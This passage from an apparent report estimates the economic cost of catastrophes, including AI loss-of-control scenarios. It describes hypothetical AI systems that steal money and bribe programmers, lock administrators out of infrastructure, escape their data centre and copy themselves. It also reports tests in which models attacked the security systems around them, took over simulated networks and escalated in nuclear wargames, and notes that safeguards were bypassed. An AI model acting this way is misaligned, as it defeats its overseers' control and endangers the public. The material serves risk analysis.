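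Such models also don't capture how investors behave in a crisis. For *Scared Strait*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, asked fund managers and companies to act out a series of Taiwan crises. In the exercise, even a collision between two fighter jets led hedge funds to sell Chinese and Taiwanese assets within hours, before anyone knew whether the crisis would grow. But the participants' decisions suggested that financial losses would substantially damage production only if the uncertainty lasted.

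Bloomberg gives no numerical probabilities for its scenarios. It describes the likelihood of a war as low for now but rising, and considers a further increase in tension, the least costly scenario, to be the most likely.

### A long loss of electricity or industry

All of these models describe economies that are damaged but still working. Banks reopen, ships take other routes, and factories in unaffected places keep running. Those conditions would not hold if many countries lost electricity for months, and economists have few tools for estimating what would follow.

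*Business Blackout* (2015), by the Cambridge centre and Lloyd's, models a smaller blackout in which attackers disable 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without power, some of them for weeks. This costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. The larger figure was about a quarter of one percent of five years' world output at the time. The loss is this small because most of the country still has electricity and can send crews, fuel and spare equipment.

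David Denkenberger, an engineer who founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, has studied disasters that leave no unaffected region to send help. His 2021 paper with three co-authors examines a loss of electricity and industry that could result from solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions or coordinated cyber attacks. Without electricity, factories can't make fertiliser or the spare parts needed to repair the grid, so the longer the outage lasts, the harder it becomes to end. The paper compares ways of protecting humanity's long-term future but doesn't estimate lost GDP. Some of its inputs came from a poll at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, so its results partly reflect the opinions of people already worried about such disasters.

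*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), a later paper by Jessica Moersdorf, Denkenberger and others, estimates yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat if the world lost its industrial infrastructure. For the first year, farmers could ration existing stocks of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Once those ran out, average yields would fall by more than a third, with the worst losses where farming is most mechanised.

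A standard calculation understates the economic damage from a food shortage because food makes up so little of rich countries' GDP. If farming produces 4% of world output and a third of that is lost, the calculation shows output falling by a little over 1%. The same rule of thumb fails for chips, but it fails much more badly for food because nothing can replace it. Governments ban food exports, and people who are short of food leave their jobs to look for it, which disrupts almost everything else the economy produces.

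Nobody has shown that a cyber attack could cause an outage on this scale. Grids in different countries use different equipment and many can run separately, so an attacker would have to disable many of them and then prevent repairs for months. The loss would be catastrophic, but there is even less evidence for estimating its probability than there is for the payments attack.

### Nuclear war

Researchers who study nuclear war usually estimate deaths and lost food. The best-known estimate is by Lili Xia and colleagues, published in *Nature Food* in 2022. They assumed that soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, then used climate and crop models to estimate how much food the world could still grow. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between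 the United States and Russia. Nearly all of these deaths would be from famine, and most would be in countries that were not bombed.

The formula used earlier for the Black Death gives a rough estimate of the lost output. If a quarter of the world's people died, output would fall by 16%, and if five of its eight billion died, it would fall by 44%. Either fall would be larger than any on record. The first figure may be too high in one respect, since famine would kill mostly poor people, who produce less in money terms. Both figures are too low in another respect, because the formula assumes that land and tools are unharmed and that survivors can work as before. A war between the United States and Russia would destroy many of the cities that produce the world's output, along with the banks, ports and governments that organise the rest.

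India and Pakistan together produce only about 4% of world output, so a model like Bloomberg's, which starts from what the fighting countries make and whom they trade with, would give a modest loss from a nuclear war between them. The true loss could be modest or the worst in history, depending on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which climate scientists dispute. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a limited nuclear exchange between the two countries and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Other researchers replied that the simulation used too little fuel for a dense city and stopped too soon.

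## Cost estimates for loss-of-control scenarios

In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues put dollar figures on disasters in which an AI system acts against its operators, which none of the models described so far covers. The figures are meant to rank published scenarios by severity, not to forecast losses, and the report gives no probabilities. The twelve estimates range from $3 billion to $543.5 trillion, but they measure such different things that the ranking is a poor guide to how far output would fall.

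### How they chose and priced the scenarios

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it gave a detailed story or argument about how AI could cause a particular outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, such as the one in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Only 12 of these described the outcome precisely enough to estimate its cost. For half of the 12, Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate for a similar disaster, and for the rest they made a rough calculation.

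Half of the 12 come from two works: *TASRA*, by Critch and Russell, and a July 2025 article by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. *TASRA*'s story about firms that run themselves counts twice because it has more than one ending. Its estimated cost is $16.7 trillion if people shut the firms down and $543.5 trillion if people die out.

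| Scenario | Estimate | Range | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals money to bribe programmers | $3 billion | $2–5 billion | Money stolen |
| Email software makes people anxious | $6.3 billion a year | None | Extra medical bills in the United States |
| AI-run power grids cause blackouts | $2.26 trillion | $0.82–3.69 trillion | Value to customers of the missing electricity |
| Military AI starts a conflict with China | $5.5 trillion | $1–10 trillion | World output lost in a year |
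| Security AI paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | $1.28–25.4 trillion | Hurricane damage, scaled up |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | $13.8–15 trillion | Output lost to covid over several years |
| People shut down self-running firms | $16.7 trillion | None | Fall in annual output, as in the Great Depression |
| AI releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | $100–140 trillion | Deaths, at $50,000 each |
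| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | $487–600 trillion | Average of a value for human lives and total world wealth |

Only three of the nine rows measure lost output. Theft transfers money without reducing production, and medical treatment adds to GDP because it is a paid service. On these figures, the two scenarios with the lowest costs would leave world output unchanged or slightly higher.

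The theft estimate also leaves out the damage to banking, which could be far greater than the sum stolen if the public learned that an AI could empty any account. In the story behind the estimate, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a programming AI copies itself onto other computers, robs the financial system, bribes people to approve its work and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. Stix and colleagues chose $3 billion because the story mentions "billions of dollars".

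Stix and colleagues plotted the estimates on a chart with severity on one axis and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop) on the other. They had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both. Each score is

100 × log(dollars) / log($550 trillion)

The theft scores 64 out of 100 and a second Great Depression scores 90, though the Depression would cost more than 5,000 times as much. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at a score of 62, or $1.4 billion. That threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment of which cyber attacks on data would count as national events. Bounded loss of control therefore starts at about 0.001% of world output.

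### The blackout estimate

In Kalra and Boudreaux's first scenario, American utilities give AI systems extensive control over the grid, and the systems turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. The systems cut off customers to balance supply and demand. People respond by buying batteries, but charging them raises demand further, so the systems restrict battery production. By 2028 some systems block human intervention altogether. China accuses the United States of releasing destabilising AI and threatens to step in.

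Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of a much simpler event, in which the United States and the European Union go without 5% to 15% of their electricity for three months. Together, the two regions used about 6.57 billion megawatt-hours in 2023, or roughly 1.64 billion in three months. Stix and colleagues valued each missing megawatt-hour using a Texas study of what customers lose in outages of 8 to 16 hours.

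| | Missing electricity | Loss per megawatt-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 million megawatt-hours | $10,000 | $0.82 trillion |
| High | 246 million megawatt-hours | $15,000 | $3.69 trillion |
| Average | | | $2.26 trillion |

The paper gives the low total as $0.82 billion. This must be a mistake for $0.82 trillion, since the average comes to $2.26 trillion only with the larger figure.

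The value per megawatt-hour looks high for a shortage that lasts three months. American GDP was $29.18 trillion in 2024, or about $7,500 for each megawatt-hour sold. At $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, losing 10% of electricity would cost as much as losing 13% to 20% of output. Losses could be that large if sudden outages ruined materials or kept factories shut after the power returned. But customers' losses also include spoiled food and cold homes, which GDP mostly leaves out. Over three months, grid operators could also learn to cut off the least important users first. If output fell only in proportion to the missing electricity, the American part of the estimate would be a quarter to a half lower.

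Even if the world lost the high total of $2.26 trillion in a year when output would otherwise have grown by 3.1%, output would still grow by 1.2%. However, this estimate covers only the triggering event, not the effects that could amplify the loss. The scenario Kalra and Boudreaux describe could be far worse, because in it AI systems seize the grid and bring two nuclear powers into conflict.

### Hurricane damage as a measure of lost output

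In another of Kalra and Boudreaux's scenarios, companies and government agencies use an AI for computer security. It works so well that by 2027 it is in use across the economy. In 2028 it starts pursuing "perfect security", treats human delays as a risk and locks administrators out of their own systems. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. When people take systems offline, the AI survives in backups and in the built-in software that starts each machine. The United States eventually asks for foreign aid.

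Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of a loss-of-control scenario by imagining a hurricane that hit the whole United States. Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87% of the island's GDP. The same share of American GDP is $25.4 trillion. For a lower figure, they scaled up the cost of Hurricane Sandy, which affected 22 million people in New York and New Jersey in 2012, to the American population and got $1.28 trillion. The average of the two estimates is $13.3 trillion.

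The Maria calculation counts damaged property as lost output. By official estimates, Puerto Rico's real GDP fell by less than 5% in 2018, the first full year after the storm. Many people kept working, and the rebuilding counted as production. A 5% fall in American GDP would be about $1.5 trillion, one-seventeenth of the Maria figure. After that loss, world output would still grow by 1.9% that year, whereas a $13.3 trillion loss would leave it 8.1% below its previous peak.

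A 5% fall could be an underestimate, because the mainland sent Puerto Rico money and repair crews on a scale that no outsider could match for the whole United States. A hurricane is also an odd comparison for this scenario, because the AI locks people out of computers but leaves the buildings standing. The loss therefore depends on how much production stops and how quickly it restarts.

Those are the assumptions that actuaries vary in the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*. They apply one method to every cyber scenario, so that the losses are comparable, then test how the result changes with the share of each industry that stops at first, the speed of recovery and the links between industries. A crude version of this for the security AI might start with half of American production stopping on the first day and the rest of the world carrying on as normal:

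| Recovery in the United States | American output lost in the first year | World output compared with its previous peak |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, complete after one year | $7.3 trillion | −3% |
| Steady, complete after two years | $10.9 trillion | −6% |
| None in the first year | $14.6 trillion | −9% |

Even the last case, in which the world's largest economy loses half its output, would not by itself be a catastrophic fall in world output. But it would surely cause some damage abroad, and only a little would be enough to make the fall catastrophic.

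### A second Great Depression

Stix and colleagues assumed that the shutdown of the self-running firms would cause a loss the size of the Great Depression, when output fell by about 15%. They applied that percentage to $111.3 trillion, their figure for world output in 2025, which gives a loss of $16.7 trillion. But $111.3 trillion is closer to the World Bank's figure for 2024. Using the 2025 figure of $118.4 trillion raises the estimate to $17.8 trillion.

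The choice of period matters much more. The 15% is the fall in output from 1929 to 1932, so $16.7 trillion is the shortfall in a single year. It leaves out the losses earlier in the decline and all those after it. Suppose output fell in three equal steps, to 95%, 90% and 85% of its peak, when it would otherwise have grown by 3.1% a year. The shortfall from that baseline over the three years would total 49% of a year's output, or $54.5 trillion.

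The story describes "decades of economic dislocation". If output stayed 15% below its baseline for 20 years, the loss would total three years' output, or about $334 trillion even if the baseline didn't grow. That is twenty times the published figure and more than half the estimated cost of extinction. Stix and colleagues call their estimate extremely conservative for this reason.

This estimate is the closest to a fall in world GDP, but the 15% is an assumption. The calculation doesn't use the number of firms people shut down or how much those firms produced.

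### War and a pandemic like covid

In Kalra and Boudreaux's scenario, conflict begins in late 2025, when an American AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam signals. China responds, other countries in the region deploy automated defences, and the systems keep misinterpreting one another. Frequent skirmishes disrupt trade. Stix and colleagues average two figures for a conflict over Taiwan, 1% and 10% of world output, to get a cost of $5.5 trillion. They cite Rhodium Group for the 1% figure, although Rhodium was not estimating lost GDP.

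The loss from a particular war could differ widely from the average. A few skirmishes might reduce world output by less than 1%, while a war that cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan might reduce it by close to 10%.

The bioweapon scenario comes from a 2024 report by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, an AI escapes from the data centre where its developers are training it, copies itself around the world and helps several terrorist groups make biological weapons. The groups release them at the same time, "throwing the world into chaos". Stix and colleagues averaged two IMF estimates of what covid cost, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion.

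Covid's $14.4 trillion cost built up over several years, and world output fell by only about 3% in 2020. If the whole cost came in one year, output would end that year 9% below its previous peak. Several engineered weapons released together may also be far worse than Covid.

The narrow range around this estimate makes it look more precise than it is. The range reflects how closely two economists' figures for covid agree, not how much the attack might differ from covid. Stix and colleagues drew such ranges on their chart as 50% confidence intervals. With only two estimates, the formula for that interval always gives the estimates themselves as the endpoints, so it adds no information about uncertainty.

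A simple average also depends mostly on the larger figure when the two are far apart. For the paralysed infrastructure, the midpoint on the chart's logarithmic scale would be $5.7 trillion, less than half the published $13.3 trillion.

### Posner's price for human extinction

The two largest estimates both rely on *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a 2004 book by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) explains that Posner was concerned with risks, such as asteroid impacts, whose worst cases could be the end of advanced civilisation or worse. To compare the cost of preventing such disasters with the expected cost of not preventing them, he priced extinction at $600 trillion. At that price, removing a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction would be worth up to $60 million.

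A hostile review in Mises Daily treated the $600 trillion as proof that the whole approach was absurd, arguing that nobody can put a dollar value on such a thing. But governments have to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, and economists inform those decisions by measuring how much money people accept for taking such risks. If workers want an extra $700 a year to take a job with an added 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, 10,000 such workers receive $7 million for each expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and it does not measure what anyone produces.

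Posner's extinction estimate values each life at $50,000, though he knew that $7 million was a typical figure for American workers. According to The Harvard Crimson, he didn't multiply the $7 million by the world's population because people in poor countries accept risks for less money and because people tend to value their lives less as a risk becomes more remote.

At $50,000 per death, Posner's $600 trillion estimate for human extinction implies 12 billion deaths, about twice the world's population in 2004. For today's 8 billion people, the total would be $400 trillion. In a talk that Reason reported, Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans, about a third of the population, at $1 quadrillion, which is more than his estimate for the death of everyone on Earth. The plague figure consisted of $700 trillion for the deaths, at $7 million each, and $300 trillion for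 pain and suffering.

Stix and colleagues averaged Posner's $600 trillion with $487 trillion, the bank UBS's estimate of all the world's wealth, reasoning that extinction would destroy the value of everything people own. The two figures are fairly close by coincidence. Wealth is a stock, and it leaves out what people would have earned from future work. The average, $543.5 trillion, is less than five years of world output, although extinction would end output permanently.

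The total output lost over an unlimited future depends on the discount rate, which is how much less each year's output counts than the previous year's. If output would have grown by 3% a year and the discount rate is 5%, the total is roughly $118.4 trillion divided by 0.02, or nearly $6,000 trillion, which is eleven times the published estimate. If the discount rate equals the growth rate, the total has no limit.

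Stix and colleagues also used $50,000 per death to estimate the cost of a highly lethal virus, a scenario from a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. An AI prepares the virus in secret, and companies need months or years to test and manufacture a vaccine, during which the AI may release more viruses. Bengio and his colleagues say only that a "significant number of people" could die. Using the Black Death as a guide, Stix and colleagues assumed that 25% to 35% of the world's people would die, which gives 2 billion to 2.8 billion deaths and a cost of $100 trillion to $140 trillion.

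World output per person is about a sixth of the American level. If the value of a life is in proportion, the American figure of $7 million becomes about $1.2 million, and the estimate rises from $120 trillion to nearly $3,000 trillion with the same assumptions about the virus. The standard formula used earlier for the Black Death counts only production and gives a far smaller loss. Output would fall by 16% if a quarter of the world's people died and by 23% if 35% did, a loss of $19 trillion to $27 trillion in a year at 2025 levels, before allowing for fear or the breakdown of essential services.

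### Which scenarios would be catastrophic falls

Treating every estimate as lost output in one year produces some impossible results. Using the best available measure of output for each scenario changes the order considerably:

| Scenario | If the whole estimate were output lost in one year | More comparable change in world output |
|---|---|---|
| Theft; anxiety | +3.1% | No fall |
| Blackouts | +1.2% | No fall |
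| Paralysed infrastructure | −8.1% | Between +1.9% and −9%, plus losses abroad |
| Conflict with China | −1.5% | About −7% for a full war over Taiwan, −12% or worse if all production that needs chips stops |
| Pandemic like covid | −9.1% | About −3% |
| Shutdown of firms | −11% | −15%, by assumption |
| Highly lethal virus | −98% | −16% to −23%, from deaths alone |
| Extinction | More than four years' output | All human output ends |

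Six of the 12 scenarios, as Stix and colleagues describe them, would cause a catastrophic fall in output: the four extinctions, the lethal virus and the shutdown of the firms. The conflict, the paralysed infrastructure and the release of several biological weapons could also cause one if they were worse than described. The blackouts could do so only if they spread well beyond the shortage used in the cost estimate. Neither the theft nor the anxiety would come close to causing one.

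Extinction belongs in a separate category whatever its estimated cost. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh said that output eventually rebounds from the shocks economists usually study. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes incidents where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. He recommends preparing for the impossible cases in advance by limiting what an AI system could attack. Cost alone can't separate recoverable scenarios from unrecoverable ones, because a long depression from which the world recovered could cost more in lost output than the $543.5 trillion assigned to extinction.

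Stix and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They call their chart experimental, say that economic impact may not be the ideal measure, and suggest that other researchers measure health or wellbeing instead. They thought some of the scenarios they left out were too uncertain for any single figure to mean much. They also warn that one kind of event can turn into another, as the blackouts do when China threatens to intervene.

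How often an outcome appears in these scenarios doesn't show how likely it is. A third of the 12 scenarios with cost estimates end in extinction, but Stix and colleagues point out that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, since there is no need to work out who survives or how much they can still produce. The 28 scenarios whose cost they couldn't estimate may include disasters that are more likely but less precisely described.

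## Tests of what AI systems can do

Stix and colleagues estimated the economic cost of scenarios in which an AI system helps to make a virus, paralyses a country's computers or pushes governments into war. Researchers have tested parts of each of these abilities. By December 2026 there was strong evidence that AI systems could take over some well-protected computer networks without human help. The evidence that they could help a beginner make a virus was mixed. In simulated nuclear crises, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often escalated, but this is only weak evidence that they could start a war.

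### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters switched off.

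Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI were therefore 0.79 times as likely to finish, but with only nine successes this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

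AI looks more useful if partial progress counts. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is reasonable evidence against a tenfold improvement for beginners using those models.

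The trial is weaker evidence about a determined attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. On the other hand, the participants used AI rather poorly. About 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Someone with training in biology would ask better questions and notice more of the models' mistakes. The models were also several generations old by late 2026, and there appears to be no comparable trial with newer ones.

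The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported a much larger effect in December 2025. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This doesn't contradict the trial, because a beginner can have a good plan and still fail to carry it out. AISI also said beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but Transformer's article gives no success rate for those without it.

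### How Anthropic rates the risk from weapons

Developers have tested newer models than the ones in the trial and reached more worrying conclusions. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could give significant help in making known weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes it as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised experts a well-funded team would need.

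Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a safety report from June 2026, put the company's strongest model above CB-1 and below CB-2. Anthropic said it was "much less clear" that this model fell below CB-2 than it had been for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers without any safeguards. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating. It has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model, and in September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

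Anthropic uses these ratings to decide which protections a model needs. They don't measure how likely an attacker is to succeed, or how much a model would raise that likelihood. Anthropic is also judging its own products. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, pointed out that the company depends on labour-intensive tests, and found that its newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

The trial and the ratings concern different people. AI could be of little use to a beginner but very useful to a team that already has trained biologists, because the team could carry out its advice. To trigger a pandemic, AI would have to enable such a team to succeed where it would otherwise fail, and no public test has shown that it can.

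### Breaking into simulated networks

The cyber tests come closer to a real attack because the AI does the whole task itself. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, six more than the next best model.

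AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that within weeks a newer version of the same model did better and also solved Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately placed way in.

| Range | Model | Tested or reported | Complete takeovers |
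|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

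The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, both less than half the figures for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The result is remarkable, but the models had several advantages. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the set-up let them reach protected parts of the network sooner than AISI intended, though they had no passwords. The network had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them. It was also small, with no cloud services and no real users.

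Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported.

### From one network to national infrastructure

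Cutting off a country's electricity would be much harder than taking over a company's computers. Grid operators have staff who watch for faults, equipment that can shut itself down safely and, in many places, controls that people can work by hand. An attacker would have to get past all of these and then prevent repairs. Cooling Tower is the more relevant range for an attack on the grid, but AISI describes both of its earlier ranges as small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered.

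A national attack would also need many successes at about the same time. Suppose it had to disable 20 separate operators, with an independent chance of success against each. At 60%, the newer Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, the chance of disabling all 20 would be about 1 in 27,000. At 90% it would be 12%, and at 99% it would be 82%, so small improvements in reliability could matter a great deal. The 12 successes out of 12 don't establish such reliability, though, because all 12 runs were against the same network. An attacker who could reach every operator through one shared supplier would need only one success.

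Some infrastructure is easier to attack than Zero Energy. Utilities and hospitals often have old systems that they can't monitor or update, which Haigh advises organisations to disconnect. For those targets, AISI's earlier ranges may be a better guide than the hardened one.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

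OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and expert assessments. In one assessment, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. A flaw in a popular browser could expose millions of people, so this evidence is more relevant to a worldwide disaster than the takeover of one company.

An outside assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more cautious. It concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but it scored only 52% on tests of evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If evasion is also its weaker skill outside the tests, defenders may still have a good chance of catching an attack before it spreads.

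The Critical rating is about what Astra can do to computers, and the evidence for it includes no estimate of the losses an attack would cause.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games over 329 total turns, in crises that ranged from a dispute over resources to a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

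| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are smaller and meant for use against military forces, while a strategic attack strikes the enemy's homeland. Each model played six games against each of its two rivals and both sides of one game against itself. That makes 14 in all, so 7% is a single case. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

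GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the difference, because the two sets of games also had different stories. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

These rates depend partly on the rules. A model playing to win has little reason to surrender, and nobody dies if it launches. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of the prompt changes nine models' decisions in a game where a nuclear launch destroys the opponent and wins outright. Several of the models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in such a game may therefore be a poor guide to what it would advise in a real crisis, and its refusal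 to answer a direct question gives limited reassurance.

Payne's games had no human players for comparison. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. If that difference persists in newer models, officials who rely on those models' advice might become more willing to escalate.

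The biggest objection is that language models don't command nuclear forces. Payne is more concerned about the use of models as advisers, which defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring. For bad advice to cause a war, leaders would have to accept it, their officers would have to carry it out and the other side would have to respond in kind. The experiments test none of those steps, so a rate of 86% in a game can't be turned into a probability of war.

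### Systems that act without instructions

In most of these tests, people told the model what to attack. Fewer tests have examined whether a system will do harm that nobody asked for, which loss of control requires. OpenAI gave its models very hard cyber tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but this kind of test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the company trained the model to pass it.

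AISI has also tested whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet, because a model that did so would be hard to switch off. Transformer reported in December 2025 that success rates had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI thought models would probably still fail in real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain new computers to run on and to keep access to them. It had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself spontaneously.

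### From a capable system to a loss of trillions

The damage from a dangerous AI ability depends partly on how many people would want to use it, which tests can't measure. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is one of the few groups known to have tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons. It had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. It later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. AI could make the most difference to a group like this, which had the intent and the money but not enough skill. If such groups appear once in several decades, even a large increase in their chance of success would produce few attacks, but a single attack could start a pandemic.

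An attacker also needs access to a capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of its strongest model. The version for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cyber security. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it, the model refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and can stop suspicious work. In 2025 AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

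Restrictions work worst for open-weight models, because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, according to AISI, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. They may take longer to match the larger advances that came afterwards. If they keep up, defenders will have months rather than years before criminals can run a model like Astra on their own computers.

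The price of running a model would not prevent a large attack. An attacker would have to break into 100,000 companies, each losing $10 million, to cause losses of $1 trillion, or 0.8% of a year's world output. At $168 a run, 100,000 runs would cost under $17 million, which a government or a rich criminal group could afford. Such an attack would still be difficult because no two companies have the same network, and each new victim makes it more likely that somebody will identify the attack and warn the rest. An attacker would have to work very fast or find a flaw that all the victims share.

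A biological attack would also have to spread. A group that made a virus would still need one that passed easily between people and caused serious illness. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus for safety, so their trial couldn't test whether AI would help a group achieve either trait. In a nuclear crisis, other governments would decide whether to widen the war.

Finally, the response would have to fail. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they can start before an attack. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a copy of its own research platform and found a fault that would have let intruders impersonate other users, which its engineers then fixed. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and Haigh now recommends dealing with known flaws within hours, which would be a big change for most organisations. AISI's ranges end when the model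 takes control of the network, but the economic loss would depend mostly on how long staff then took to notice, whether they could keep essential services running and how soon they could restore the rest.

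## AI incidents so far and what they cost

AI systems have broken into more than 100 real organisations, mostly for criminals or spies but sometimes during tests that went wrong. Nobody has shown that any of these incidents lowered a country's output. The largest official figure for crime involving AI is the $893 million in losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025, which is less than 0.001% of that year's world output.

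### Espionage run mostly by AI

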